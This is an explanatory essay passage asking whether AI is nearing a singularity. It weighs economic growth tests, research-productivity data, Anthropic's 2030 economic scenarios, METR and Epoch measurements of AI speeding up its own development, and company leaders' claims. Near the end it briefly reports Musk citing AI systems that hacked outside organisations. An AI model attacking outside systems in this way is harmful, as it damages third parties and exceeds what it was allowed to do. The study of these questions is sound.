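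In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published an article in the magazine Asterisk with several of the people behind AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. The two groups agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone developed a strong form of AGI, and that such an AGI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it in the near future. They therefore disagree largely about whether one is coming soon.

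*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes prominent debates about the future of AI as philosophical disagreements about how technology changes over time. The examples people choose fit this view, since someone who compares AI to electric motors will expect decades of adjustment, while someone who compares it to the atomic bomb will expect a sudden break. But researchers could also test part of the dispute, for instance by measuring how much a laboratory's progress slows when it has no data from users.

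### Who has changed their mind?

Hofstadter's change of mind is the best known. In 2008 he did not want to live in a world with intelligent machines, saying such a world "would be too alien for me". He thought that if Kurzweil's ideas came true, it "certainly would spell the end of human life", according to Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future* (2008). He was calm about this because he believed such machines were very far away.

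In a 2023 interview, he said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. Computers had beaten the best players at chess and then Go, and language models had learned to do things he had not thought possible for networks with such a simple design. He was no longer sure that machines would take centuries to overtake people. He still expected much the same consequences when they did, so the earlier date frightened him.

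Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern neural networks possible, also brought his dates forward in 2023. He had thought that machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. He changed his mind partly because identical copies of a network can learn different things and then share them directly, whereas people teach each other slowly through language. Aaronson went to work on AI safety at OpenAI in 2022, fourteen years after he wrote *The Singularity Is Far*.

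Hofstadter and Hinton changed their minds mainly about how soon machines will surpass people. Hinton's point about sharing also gives some reason to expect faster progress afterwards, but it doesn't show that each improvement will make the next one come sooner. Hawkins could accept both men's new dates and still give the answer he gave in 2008, because he already expected machines to become more intelligent than people.

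## What do economic growth and research productivity show?

If AI set off runaway progress, the effects should eventually appear in economic statistics. Output would grow faster every year, companies would invest heavily in computers and software, and a growing share of income would go to the owners of that equipment instead of to workers. Governments have measured these things for decades, so economists can look for signs of an approaching singularity.

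### Seven tests for an economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the Yale economist William Nordhaus defined a singularity as the time when the economy starts growing by more than 20% a year, which would double it in less than four years. Cheaper computing need not have this effect, he argued, because most goods still require labour, energy and materials. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily information can replace other goods and inputs. If it is above 1, businesses and consumers switch to information as it gets cheaper, until the fast-improving sector dominates the economy. With an elasticity below 1, they end up spending most of their money on things that aren't improving, which holds back growth.

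He simulated an economy with a fixed number of workers, an elasticity of 1.25 and information technology that improved by 10% a year. Growth became extremely fast after about 70 years. By year 80, wages were growing by 200% a year, although workers' share of income had become tiny. Unlike output on a hyperbolic curve, output in this model never becomes infinite, but its growth rate has no ceiling.

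Nordhaus derived six tests from this model and added one for consumer spending. He applied them to American data that mostly ended between 2012 and 2014:

| If a singularity were approaching | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers would spend a growing share of their money on goods that are quickly getting cheaper | Spending shifted slightly towards goods that were getting relatively dearer | Failed |
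| Productivity growth would accelerate | It averaged 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014 and drifted slightly downwards | Failed |
| Capital's share of income would rise towards 100% | It rose by almost half a percentage point a year after 2000 | Passed |
| Capital goods would get cheaper ever faster, relative to wages | They got cheaper by 1.5% a year in the 1990s and 0.5% a year from 2000 to 2012 | Failed |
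| The stock of capital would grow much faster than output | It grew slightly more slowly | Failed |
| Information would make up a growing share of capital | Software, research and other intellectual property rose from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Passed |
| Wages would accelerate | They grew by 2.0% a year in the 1990s and 1.1% a year from 2000 to 2013 | Failed |

Even the two tests that were passed suggest that any singularity is far off. In the simulation, growth exceeds 20% a year once capital receives about 80% of income. If capital's share kept rising at its recent rate, it would reach that level in about 2100, give or take twenty years. Information's share of capital would take more than a century to reach the same level.

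These dates deserve little weight. Nordhaus cautions that capital's share may have risen for reasons unrelated to computers, such as housing. He also extended the trends at a steady pace, although his theory implies that they would accelerate. If a singularity is coming by this route, it will probably come sooner than his dates.

Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, objected that official statistics missed an explosion of productivity in Silicon Valley, partly because so many of its products are free. Nordhaus estimated that the unmeasured value of people's personal time online was about $135 billion in 2015. Counting it would have added only 0.04 percentage points a year to productivity growth since 1995, far too little to hide a singularity.

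A more serious limitation is that growth accelerates in the model even though the rate of innovation never changes, as the Overcoming Bias blog post *Failed Singularity Model* notes. The tests measure whether information technology is gradually taking over the whole economy. In 2015 they were good evidence that no such process was far advanced. They are much weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion, which could start in one laboratory and not appear in national statistics until companies used the results.

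### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Research productivity is closer to what an intelligence explosion depends on. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured it by splitting growth into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

If each researcher stayed equally productive, a fixed number of researchers would improve a technology by the same percentage every year. Economists including Charles Jones, who wrote the standard research equation, checked whether this held for several technologies.

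Their best-known example is Moore's law, under which the density of chips has grown steadily by about 35% a year since the early 1970s. By the time of the study, maintaining that growth took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Research productivity in chips had therefore fallen by an average of 6.8% a year, which halves it every decade. It fell by about 5% a year in research on crop yields, and at a similar rate in research on cancer and heart disease. It also fell at more than 85% of the companies sampled.

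Ideas might become harder to find in each existing field while new fields open up, so the economists repeated the calculation for the whole American economy. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing spending on research and other creative work by the wages of highly educated people. This measure is rough because the spending includes films, books and music. By this measure, research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has slowed a little. Research productivity has therefore fallen by a factor of 41, or just over 5% a year.

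*Must-Read*, a comment published by the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, calls it odd to treat exponential growth as normal. After 25 doublings, chips were about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s. The next doubling adds as much density as all the earlier ones together, so it is no surprise that it takes more people. Bloom and colleagues partly concede this, writing that a more accurate title for their paper would be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" But percentages are the right measure for the dispute about a singularity, because an acceleration requires the percentage growth rate to rise.

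The findings are a strong argument against a singularity that relies on human researchers. In a later model, discussed below, Jones and others use the same data to estimate that research input must grow by about 3.1% for every 1% of lasting growth in productivity. Doubling productivity then takes about 8.6 times the research input (2^3.1). Research effort in the United States has grown by 4.3% a year, which should support productivity growth of about 1.4% a year, close to what the country has had. Governments and companies can add researchers for a while by educating and hiring more people, but not indefinitely unless the population grows, so without machines, growth will probably slow.

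If AI supplies the researchers, their number no longer depends on the population. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, made a similar argument in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) meetings in Bangkok in October 2026. In *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) accepts that research productivity has been falling for half a century, but says that AI systems can now extend and automate human labour. On the estimate of 3.1, research input that grew by 50% a year would eventually support productivity growth of about 14% a year. That would transform the economy, but the growth rate would still be constant. It would rise only if the research made research input grow faster. The falling productivity of human researchers shows how much extra research each improvement would need, but not whether research input would accelerate in this way.

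### Gordon's slowdown and Huebner's patents

The economist Robert Gordon expects slower growth mainly because he thinks future inventions will change life less than past ones did. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argues that electricity, running water, the car and modern medicine changed daily life between 1870 and 1970 in ways that can happen only once. Productivity grew only about a third as fast after 1970 as in the half-century before. He treats the faster growth of 1996 to 2004, when businesses adopted the Internet, as a temporary exception.

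Gordon's history is a good answer to Kurzweil's claim that all technology keeps accelerating, since growth was slower during the computer age. His forecast is less convincing. Computers did less for productivity than electricity did, but a machine that could do most kinds of work would have no precedent in his data.

In 2005 the physicist Jonathan Huebner claimed that innovation had been declining for more than a century. He took over 7,000 events from a history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by the world's population. The rate peaked in 1873. Patents granted to Americans, divided by the American population, peaked in 1915. He expected innovation per person to fall to the level of the Dark Ages by about 2024.

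Dividing by population makes the decline look more important than it is. There were over four times as many people in 2005 as in 1873, so the rate per person could have fallen by three-quarters without any fall in the total. The list of events also depends on the judgment of historians, who may not yet know which recent inventions will matter. Americans received about 0.5 patents per thousand people in 2019, compared with roughly 0.4 at the supposed peak. That rise doesn't prove that innovation increased, because companies also patent to protect themselves in court and can now patent many kinds of software. Patent counts are too sensitive to law and business strategy to support either side.

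### Growth has changed speed before

In a 2000 paper, Robin Hanson looked much further back than Gordon, fitting estimates of world output over two million years and finding three periods of roughly exponential growth. The hunter-gatherer economy doubled roughly every 225,000 years, the farming economy every 900 years and the industrial economy every 15. Growth therefore became about 250 times faster with farming and 60 times faster with industry. Another jump of similar size would reduce the doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

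This is a weak basis for predicting a date or a speed, because there have been only two jumps and the estimates for early periods are largely guesses about how many people were alive. But the pattern shows that a long period of steady growth is little evidence that growth will stay steady. An economist in 1700 could have looked back on thousands of years of output growing by less than 0.1% a year, applied tests like those of Nordhaus, and found no sign of the faster growth to come.

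Growth theory explains the earlier acceleration as a feedback loop. For most of history, a larger population had more ideas, better ideas produced more food, and more food supported a larger population. The loop broke when population growth slowed, but AI systems that could do the work of people might restore it, since companies could use the extra output to build more AI systems.

### How much can the remaining tasks hold back?

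*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones first circulated in 2017, models the economy as a collection of tasks that machines gradually take over. If the economy needs some of every task, the tasks machines can't do become the bottleneck, and most spending ends up going to them. Growth may then stay at its usual rate even though automation never stops.

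The size of this obstacle depends on how many tasks remain. Suppose that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and labour is the only other input. If AI did half of all tasks at no cost, and the workers moved to the other half, output would at most quadruple. Output could rise a hundredfold if AI did 90% of the tasks, and ten-thousandfold if it did 99%. A few tasks that AI cannot do would therefore rule out infinite growth, but not a singularity in the looser sense of a break in history.

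If machines can do every task, output is proportional to *A* × *K*, where *A* is the level of technology and *K* is the stock of machines. When people invest a fixed fraction *s* of output in new machines, the stock grows at the rate *s* × *A*, ignoring wear and tear. An improvement in technology then permanently raises the growth rate, whereas in an ordinary economy it raises only the level of output. If machines also do the research, growing output funds more AI researchers, who improve *A*, and output in the formula becomes infinite at a finite date.

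This happens even if ideas get harder to find as quickly as Bloom and colleagues estimate. An explosion in software alone requires returns to research, *r*, above 1 because the number of chips is fixed. Here the economy keeps building more machines, so a much lower *r* is enough. Their estimate of 3.1 corresponds to an *r* of about 0.32. If production also needs a fixed resource such as land, the simplest version of the model still explodes as long as *r* and the machines' share of income add up to more than 1. With *r* at 0.32, fixed resources would have to account for about a third of all income to prevent an explosion.

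The result depends heavily on complete automation, including physical work, and on nothing else getting in the way. In a 2023 review of the arguments for explosive growth, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu examined nine objections of this kind, including regulation, physical bottlenecks and slow automation. They thought most were unlikely to be decisive, and found it plausible that AI able to replace human labour broadly would make growth about ten times faster, but concluded that nobody could justify high confidence in this. Such models warrant the same caution, because their finding that falling research productivity doesn't rule out an explosion depends mostly on the assumption that machines can do everything.

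### Anthropic's figures for 2030

In his Bangkok lecture, Clark presented an extreme scenario from a model by Anthropic's economists, in which American output reaches about $44 trillion in 2030. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes three scenarios that start from the same estimates of AI use in mid-2026, and attaches no probabilities to them. The dollar figures, at 2025 prices, come from Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* and imply output of about $33.5 trillion without AI.

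| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain when they do | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| **Results in 2030** | | | |
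| Output | $34.1 trillion | $36.3 trillion | $44.4 trillion |
| Output compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Capital's share of income | 40.6% | 43.9% | 54.8% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of all work that involves AI, which is 4%, 12% or 30%. Productivity across the economy rises by roughly that share multiplied by the gain on each task (as a natural logarithm, so 57% counts as 0.45) and by labour's 60% share of income. In the substantial case, this comes to about 3%. Output rises by more than productivity because companies also invest more. In the extreme case, productivity is 13% higher than without AI and the capital stock is 56% higher. A rough calculation suggests the extra capital adds more to output than the extra productivity does.

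Press reports slightly overstated the extreme case. Asianet Newsable, for example, described $44 trillion as a rise of nearly 50% from the current $30.77 trillion. The rise is about 44%, and about a fifth of it would have happened without AI.

The extreme case isn't a singularity. Its growth rate of 15.4% is below the 20% threshold Nordhaus chose, and it comes from automating a large amount of existing work within a few years. AI hardly speeds up research in the model. Research receives the same share of output with or without AI, so when AI raises output by 32%, the research budget also rises by 32%. New ideas then take decades to have their full effect. By 2030 the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger than it would be without AI.

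Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot produce a singularity, because in it, better research doesn't improve AI systems. They set the gains from AI in advance, including any from recursive self-improvement. They consider their estimate of AI's effect on research a likely lower bound, and Anthropic reports that more than one outside reviewer thought it might be too low. The scenarios are therefore poor evidence for or against runaway progress, but more useful for showing how much automation it would take to make the economy grow several times faster.

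The extreme figure could be too high because of what the model omits. It calculates what the economy could produce, but not whether people who had lost their jobs could afford to buy it (Fortune, 2026). It also leaves out financial crises and government policy. Rapid advances in robotics could raise output, but the economists assume none before 2030. Reviewers disagreed about the range. Some considered the extreme case a thought experiment, while others thought the modest case understated what was already visible in the data.

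### Which path do current figures fit?

So far, American growth looks most like the modest case. The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* reports that in October 2026 the IMF forecast growth of 2.3% for both 2026 and 2027. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey of economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public, found that the median respondent in every group expected growth of 2.5% a year by 2030.

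Even this growth is weak evidence that AI makes people more productive. Building a data centre adds to output whether or not anyone later uses it profitably, although in the United States imported equipment offsets much of the gain. Business Standard's *Global economy nears limits of resilience as energy squeeze persists* reports the IMF's view that it "remains to be seen" whether the surge in demand will raise productivity growth. The IMF's forecast also assumes that the AI boom will moderate, as The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) notes, so it isn't independent evidence against the extreme case.

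Anton Korinek and colleagues think the small effects to date may mean that AI will turn out to be a modest technology, or that the economy is at the very beginning of a more extreme path. Korinek told Axios (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026) that the next year or two would show how fast AI is improving and spreading.

The paper's formulas give rough estimates of economic growth over the year to mid-2027, about 3% in the substantial case and close to 5% in the extreme one. The American economy grew by 4.7% in 1999, at the height of the dot-com boom, so one year of such growth could be an ordinary boom, especially with so much construction under way. Productivity would be a better guide. In the model, it grows by about 1% a year without AI, and by 2030 it would be growing by 1.2% a year in the modest case and 7.3% in the extreme one.

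## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

If AI research is accelerating, the effect should appear in the laboratories' own progress before it appears in national statistics. Several groups tried to measure it in 2026. Their estimates range from a slight gain to a twelvefold one, largely because the groups measured different things.

### Output, pace and acceleration

If a laboratory's engineers write eight times as much code, its models may still not improve any faster, because the extra code may be of little use or may have to wait for a training run. Even if the models start improving twice as fast, that speedup may happen only once. An intelligence explosion requires the better models to keep raising the pace of improvement.

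Three hypothetical laboratories score their best models on the same scale. In the first, AI doesn't help with research at all. In the second, it doubles the pace of research once, after a year. In the third, each year's models double the pace of the next year's research.

| Points gained | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
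| One doubling of the pace | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 70 |
| A doubling every year | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 150 |

After two years, the second and third laboratories have identical records. Progress has doubled in both, but only the third is heading for an explosion. If every 10 points represents a doubling of some ability, even the first laboratory is improving exponentially.

### How long a task can AI complete?

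METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, and gives the same tasks to each model. The shortest take people about a second. The hardest group in the original set contains problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. METR then fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the time people need. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

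| Model | Date | Time horizon at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* of January 2026. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In January, METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024 and every 196 days since 2019. The faster rate multiplies the horizon by 17 in a year and the slower one by 3.6. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave a doubling time of roughly four months, which would multiply the horizon by eight in a year.

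A 50% success rate is not much use to someone who needs the work done. On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A researcher who gave it five-hour jobs would have to check every result and redo about half.

METR is also running out of hard tasks. In January it raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (Metavert, *METR Benchmarking*), but it considers any time horizon it measures above 16 hours unreliable. Sixteen hours is two working days, and a research project takes weeks or months. Longer tasks are expensive to add because METR needs to know how long skilled people take to finish them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,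 November 2026) concluded from METR's tests of public models that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving fast and getting harder to measure.

### Has the whole field accelerated?

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch estimates the difficulty of the benchmarks and the ability of the models together, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

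Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. A later estimate, with data up to September 2026, puts the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, the rate was about 16 points a year. So progress at the public frontier sped up once, in 2024, and has been fairly steady since, which matches the second row in the table of imaginary laboratories.

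Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves, including straight lines and hyperbolas, to past data on four measures of AI capability and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributes it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Human researchers developed that method, so faster progress in AI does not necessarily mean that AI is doing the research.

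A total can also accelerate when each of its parts grows at a steady rate. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of it. For example, if one company earns 9 and triples every year while another earns 1 and grows tenfold, their total grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third. Todd asked whether Anthropic could keep up its rate once it made up most of the total.

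### The companies' own figures

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because the figure measures quantity, not quality. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, calculated that if the code is as good and as concise as before, standard economic models all imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree.

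Estimates of the speedup depend heavily on their assumptions. In one common model, multiplying an input by eight multiplies output by 8 to the power of that input's share. If coding makes up a third of the value of research, output doubles, but if it makes up a fifth, output rises only 1.5-fold. If the code is also twice as wordy as it used to be, the real increase in code is fourfold, and output rises 1.6-fold with a one-third share.

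Anthropic also tests each new model on how much faster it can make training code run. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. On the hardest and least specified coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. Tom's Hardware points out that nobody has audited these figures and that they appeared days after Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. The speed test is close to real AI research, but it has a clear goal that a computer can check, unlike choosing which experiment to run next.

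Surveys of users are even less reliable. METR (2026) asked people how AI tools had changed the value and speed of their work. The median answers were 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the measure, and 3 times for speed. People may finish three times as many small jobs without producing three times as much value. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examined a fourfold productivity figure for Anthropic's staff. It interpreted the figure, at its strongest, to mean that Anthropic would do equally well if its technical employees lost all AI help but could do four hours' work in every hour. The author thought it very unlikely that AI was worth that much.

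To avoid relying on self-reports, METR (2026) ran an experiment in which software developers did some tasks with AI and some without. For the 47 developers recruited for the second round, the estimated effect was only 4%, and the confidence interval included zero. But people who rely on AI may refuse to join such an experiment, or leave out the tasks where they would miss it most. METR thinks AI probably did speed up developers in late 2025, and that the effect could be much larger among the people and tasks missing from its data.

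In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so a bias toward Claude could inflate the share, and a change in that bias could distort the trend. The two figures are also consistent with very different forecasts. Assuming the share was 1% in February, it would reach 100% in early 2028 if it rose in a straight line, or in November 2026 if it kept growing by the same percentage each month.

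OpenAI announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. This claim too rests on the company's own measurements. People had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours, so the system can save researchers time but cannot run a laboratory. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that OpenAI's next target, set for March 2028, is an AI researcher that can advance the field itself.

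### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied Anthropic's research. Its staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training, headcount and the use of AI. They did not request or receive access to the unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

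Most of METR's team concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR also applied this index to unreleased models, which it dated by when most Anthropic employees could use them. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express.

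| Measure | Result, compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Index, main analysis | 1.9 times |
| Same analysis, 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Index, other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index, including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. The estimate ranges from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, depending on how task difficulty is assumed to be distributed, and most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

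According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR has two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Anthropic may also have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that the index favours tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, so progress on "messy" work may have been slower. METR might instead have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months and the index has sometimes understated practical gains.

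It was harder to explain the acceleration than to measure it. METR is confident that the computing power used for training did not start growing faster, though it kept growing, as it had during the slower period. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR's rough guess is that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

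In informal polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about twelve times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and speeding up employees does not speed up the company by the same amount. For example, a ten-week project might involve six weeks of staff work and four weeks of waiting for training runs. If staff worked twelve times as fast, their part would take half a week and the whole project four and a half weeks, so it would finish only about 2.2 times as fast.

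METR could publish its main conclusions but not most of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove anything confidential from the report, and METR had the right to disclose any removals. The hidden material includes estimates of how fast algorithms are improving and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which he argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster.

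That is a plausible reason for secrecy, but it means outsiders can't tell whether the judgment is sound. METR acknowledges that the public has to trust it more than is ideal. It also disclosed that a team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the person's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR depends on such companies for future access, which gives it some reason to be lenient, but in this case it criticised Anthropic publicly.

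### Anthropic's lower estimates

Anthropic had been more cautious in public. According to Benzinga's (2026) summary of its August risk report, AI was making research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. Anthropic had become less sure of this because models were reaching the top scores on its most concrete tests. In the private version, its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the real figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the private indicators.

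METR concluded that Anthropic's public report "overall understates" the acceleration, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. After Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) had already objected that a staff survey with few respondents and coarse questions was little evidence about the overall risk.

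In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the document that describes a model's tests and risks), Anthropic still found that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of AI development. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The later card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7 times. METR said its own figure of 1.9 was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. With public models alone, one could still argue that Mythos had brought a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same.

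The card and METR's report conflict less than the headlines suggest, because they address slightly different questions. METR's doubling includes every cause. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. The same calculation gives 2.6 for METR's high figure of 3 and 1.24 for its low figure of 1.3, so the evidence doesn't settle whether AI alone has doubled the pace of progress. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the report together with Anthropic's safety policy and thought the company had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stands against that policy.

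### Does the acceleration sustain itself?

Doubling the pace of AI development would be a considerable achievement even if it happened only once, and some specialists had not expected it. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. But a self-sustaining loop needs a series of speed-ups, not just one.

People still do the most important work, which is the strongest reason to think that no such loop exists yet. METR found that AI could not make highly significant contributions to the central parts of model training on its own. AI mainly helps researchers, for instance by coding experiments they would once have skipped because setup took a day or two. The time that training runs take limits how much this help can speed up a project. In the ten-week project above, even infinitely fast staff would have to wait four weeks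 for the runs, so the project could go at most 2.5 times as fast unless AI also shortened them.

The writer Ramez Naam raised a different objection in a September 2026 article called "Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?" He interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, rising benchmark scores may be a poor measure of the ability AI needs to speed up its own development. However, his evidence comes from OpenAI, while METR's estimate relies heavily on models that Anthropic had not released.

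METR sees a significant risk that progress will speed up further. Researchers told METR they saw early signs that AI would soon contribute more on its own, and METR found no major shortage of data, computing power or new algorithms that would stop progress in the next twelve months. It isn't confident about the bottlenecks, because its view of them changed several times as it learned more. Even without a bottleneck, progress could continue without accelerating.

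In a July 2026 note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed a new economic model of whether this feedback could sustain itself. The answer depends on the returns to research, which nobody has measured well. A third period of data from Anthropic would help. If its models were improving at four times the old pace by late 2027, the one-off doubling in the second row of the first table would no longer fit the data. Someone would also have to check that the extra speed didn't come just from many more chips and researchers, which Anthropic's rapidly growing revenue could pay for.

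### The claims that the singularity has begun

Several heads of AI companies have already announced the singularity. Clark gave the most developed version in a lecture at the IMF meetings on 17 October 2026. He defined the singularity as a future in which AI drastically speeds up science and technology as a whole, until people struggle to keep up, and said there was convincing evidence from that year that it had begun. His definition describes a broad form of accelerating change, but he also quoted Vinge's stronger claim about machines that create better machines.

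Clark cited AI's proposed solutions to long-standing mathematical problems, viruses that researchers had designed with AI, and systems that operate laboratory equipment. He also said that Anthropic's researchers now write almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. These examples are impressive, but Clark himself called them the first signs that AI may be capable of frontier science, and he said science as a whole would accelerate in "the coming years". So by his own definition, he claimed that a singularity had begun but gave evidence only that one could begin. Counting discoveries over time would test more directly whether science is accelerating. In August, Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR began looking for such an acceleration in public records from computer security, mathematics and algorithms.

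Altman's claim in July that the singularity had begun needs less evidence, since he meant only a long period of exponential growth. On that definition he may well be right, but the singularity could equally have begun with the transistor. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* reports that Musk pointed to AI systems that had hacked outside organisations and solved open mathematical problems, but these examples don't define the singularity. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, has suggested that we are in the early stages. Without a criterion for when those stages end, no observation could show that he is wrong.

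Gary Marcus, replying with Good's idea in mind, takes the singularity to mean a step beyond AGI, to machines that can do anything an expert can and much more. He calls the suggestion that AI has got there "laughable". He and Miles Brundage drew up ten tasks for an AGI, including writing Oscar-worthy screenplays and making Nobel-worthy discoveries. Marcus is right that no system has far surpassed people in nearly every field. The list is less useful as an early warning, because a machine could automate AI research without being able to write a good film.

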